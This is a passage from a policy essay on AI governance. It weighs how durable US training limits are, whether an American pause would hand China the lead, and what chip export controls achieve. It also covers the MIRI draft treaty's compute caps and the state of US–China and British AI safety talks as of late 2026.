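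Only Congress can repeal a statute, and the Senate's 60-vote rule, which makes a limit hard to pass, would also make it hard to repeal. But an administration can still undermine a statute by approving licences freely or leaving blacklists out of date. In 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that automatically extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm, then shelved it after Beijing threatened retaliation. By June 2026, additions to the Entity List, the department's main trade blacklist, were on course to be the fewest in a decade.

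Limits with an end date lapse without being repealed. The ban in the defence bill, for example, may last only 18 months. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that in November 2026 Trump suggested the United States could sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

### Whether a limit hands the lead to China

Opponents of a training limit argue that it would bind only the country that passed it. American developers would stop while Chinese developers carried on, and China would soon have the most capable models. It might then keep the lead permanently, because a model that speeds up AI research helps its owner build the next one sooner. In their view, America would lose military and economic power without becoming any safer, since the dangerous system would still exist in a country where American voters and regulators have no say.

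Scher and colleagues want a halt, but they accept much of this argument. They estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The gap in computing power is much larger than you would expect from a six-month lag. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so a sevenfold gap would normally mean a lag of about 14 months. Chinese developers probably make up some of the difference by distilling American models and using published research.

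China could also catch up with a paused America more easily than it could move far beyond it. If 660,000 H100s are a third of China's computing power, the total was about 2 million at the end of 2025. A training run of 2.5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days needs about 720,000 H100s, so one Chinese developer would have had to use more than a third of the country's computing power. Beijing could arrange that, but it would struggle to keep multiplying the size of its runs by five every year without many more chips.

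Representative Greg Casar answered the objection differently in an interview carried by KMUW, comparing the race to one in which whoever crosses the finish line falls off a "steep, deadly cliff". The comparison will convince people who think nobody could control superintelligence, but those who think the winner would control it have even more reason to want America to win. Casar also argued that American limits would slow China because Chinese developers train on American models. That is plausible while they are behind, but the limits would give them no reason to stop once they had caught up.

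The objection is therefore strong against a long American halt that no other country matches, but weaker against a pause of a few months or rules that delay American developers by less than their lead. How much time America has also depends on whether chip controls keep working.

### Whether export controls help China in the end

Supporters of export controls say the controls are widening the gap between Chinese and American chipmakers. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Feith points to extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which the United States and the Netherlands have kept out of China since 2019. The scale of smuggling also suggests that Chinese companies mean it when they complain of a chip shortage.

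Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, though they could train on Chinese ones at a higher cost.

The opposing argument is that controls give Chinese companies a reason to build what they would otherwise buy. Asia Times (2026) described this as the consensus among Chinese state media and commentators. Both have an interest in persuading Washington that its controls are futile, but the argument is plausible because Huawei has a protected home market.

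Feith replies that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls, and that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without comparable American restrictions. This is good evidence that selling chips to China would not make it abandon its own industry. But it also shows that Chinese industrial policy often succeeds, which is a reason to doubt that controls will keep working for decades.

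Both sides may be right over different periods. The controls can reduce China's supply of chips this year and still speed up the growth of an independent Chinese industry that matters in the 2030s. In that case, they would support a short American pause quite well but a long one badly. A halt meant to last until researchers solve the AI control problem would need China's consent.

### What an agreement would require

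Campaigners have been drafting such agreements for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The MIRI draft is more detailed about how governments would check on one another:

- It bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025.
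- Governments restrict research that would make general AI models more capable or would undermine monitoring. People may still use existing models and develop narrow systems such as self-driving cars.
- The United States and China lead the council that runs the agreement. Countries outside it face controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions, and possibly direct action to disrupt a dangerous project.

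Sixteen H100s would take 18 days to do 10^22 operations and about five years to do 10^24. Anyone trying to reach 10^24 in 100 days would have to link 18 such groups without being noticed. So the cap on unmonitored chips makes cheating slow or conspicuous, at least with today's algorithms. Because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed, the draft also restricts research.

The treaty would have serious drawbacks. It would stop many companies far behind the frontier, possibly for decades. A run of 10^24 operations costs only about $2 million at $3 per chip-hour, and DeepSeek's V3 model from 2024 took more than three times that much compute. The treaty's research limits would affect thousands or tens of thousands of people, and officials would check on them through interviews and whistleblowers. In the United States, these limits would almost certainly face a free-speech challenge.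 Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but think a few people controlling a superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom.

They also acknowledge that the treaty would give up America's lead and that neither government is ready to sign. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the limits in stages.

### Where the talks stand

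The talks so far concern warnings and testing, and nobody in them has proposed a cap on training.

| Initiative | What governments would accept | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | Caps on training and unmonitored chips | Researchers' proposal |
| US–China dialogue | Exchanges on risks and testing, and alerts about serious incidents | Announced in September |
| Shenzhen understanding | Human involvement in military decisions | Described by the US Treasury secretary in November |
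| Manchester Compact | Human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit | Britain hopes to agree it in November 2027 |

Trump and Xi decided to begin official talks on AI in May 2026, two years after the previous round, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. The US sent technical experts to the earlier talks, in Geneva, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. In September 2026 the two leaders set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

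Even the incident channel needs laws that the United States lacks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. A federal reporting law such as the FRONTIER Act would therefore help diplomacy even if it didn't limit training. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that support from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models and set thresholds.

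Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, Bessent said the two sides had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi called for keeping AI under human control. Trump repeated his opposition to international regulation of AI at the regional summit, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

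Xi's statement sounds closer to what campaigners want, but it contains no commitment that an inspector could check. Chip controls also complicate the talks. Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the November rule on renting chips. The United States could offer to relax such controls in return for inspections, but doing so would give up the advantage that makes an American pause less risky.

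Britain's proposal is aimed at more countries and has a later date. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails for the Manchester Compact, and the AI Security Institute will publish draft international standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month. The first is that AI does what people want and that people can tell when it goes wrong and step in. Yet the institute has told the prime minister that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If governments took the first guardrail literally, they could not allow companies to build such systems until there was reliable evidence. They are more likely to sign a principle that each can interpret for itself.

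### When attention moves on

Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had gained prominence since he took office in July. That interest grew in five months and could fade as quickly. No researcher appears to have measured how long public attention protects a technology law, so the evidence comes from individual cases.

The Megaspeed case suggests that public attention affects enforcement. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 on questions about whether the company was involved in smuggling. Commerce agents had investigated it for months, but the case went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, according to Lau and colleagues. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 25 days after reporting by The New York Times made the company a national scandal. The timing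 makes it look as though publicity forced the decision, although investigators may have needed until then to gather evidence.

Organised groups can keep watching after voters lose interest. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter urging the congressional committees that set budgets to give BIS the extra $215 million the president had requested. Few voters will follow that decision, though it affects how many smugglers the bureau can catch. Democrats have promised to investigate Nvidia and chip exports when they take control of Congress in January, and hearings can bring neglected enforcement back into the news.

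Some limits need less protection because they are hard to undo. Germany's nuclear phase-out survived an energy crisis partly because most of the reactors had already closed. A pause on training would be easy to undo, because the developer would keep its chips and most of its staff and could start training again the day after a repeal. Every month of the pause would cost it money, so it would have a constant reason to lobby for repeal, while most voters would think about the law only after an incident. Limits on chip sales to China are easier to sustain, because Nvidia can sell the same chips elsewhere as long as demand exceeds supply.

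Legislators can also make a regulator less dependent on public attention by giving it its own income, as New York did by charging developers fees. A future governor could still appoint a director who does not want to use the regulator's powers.
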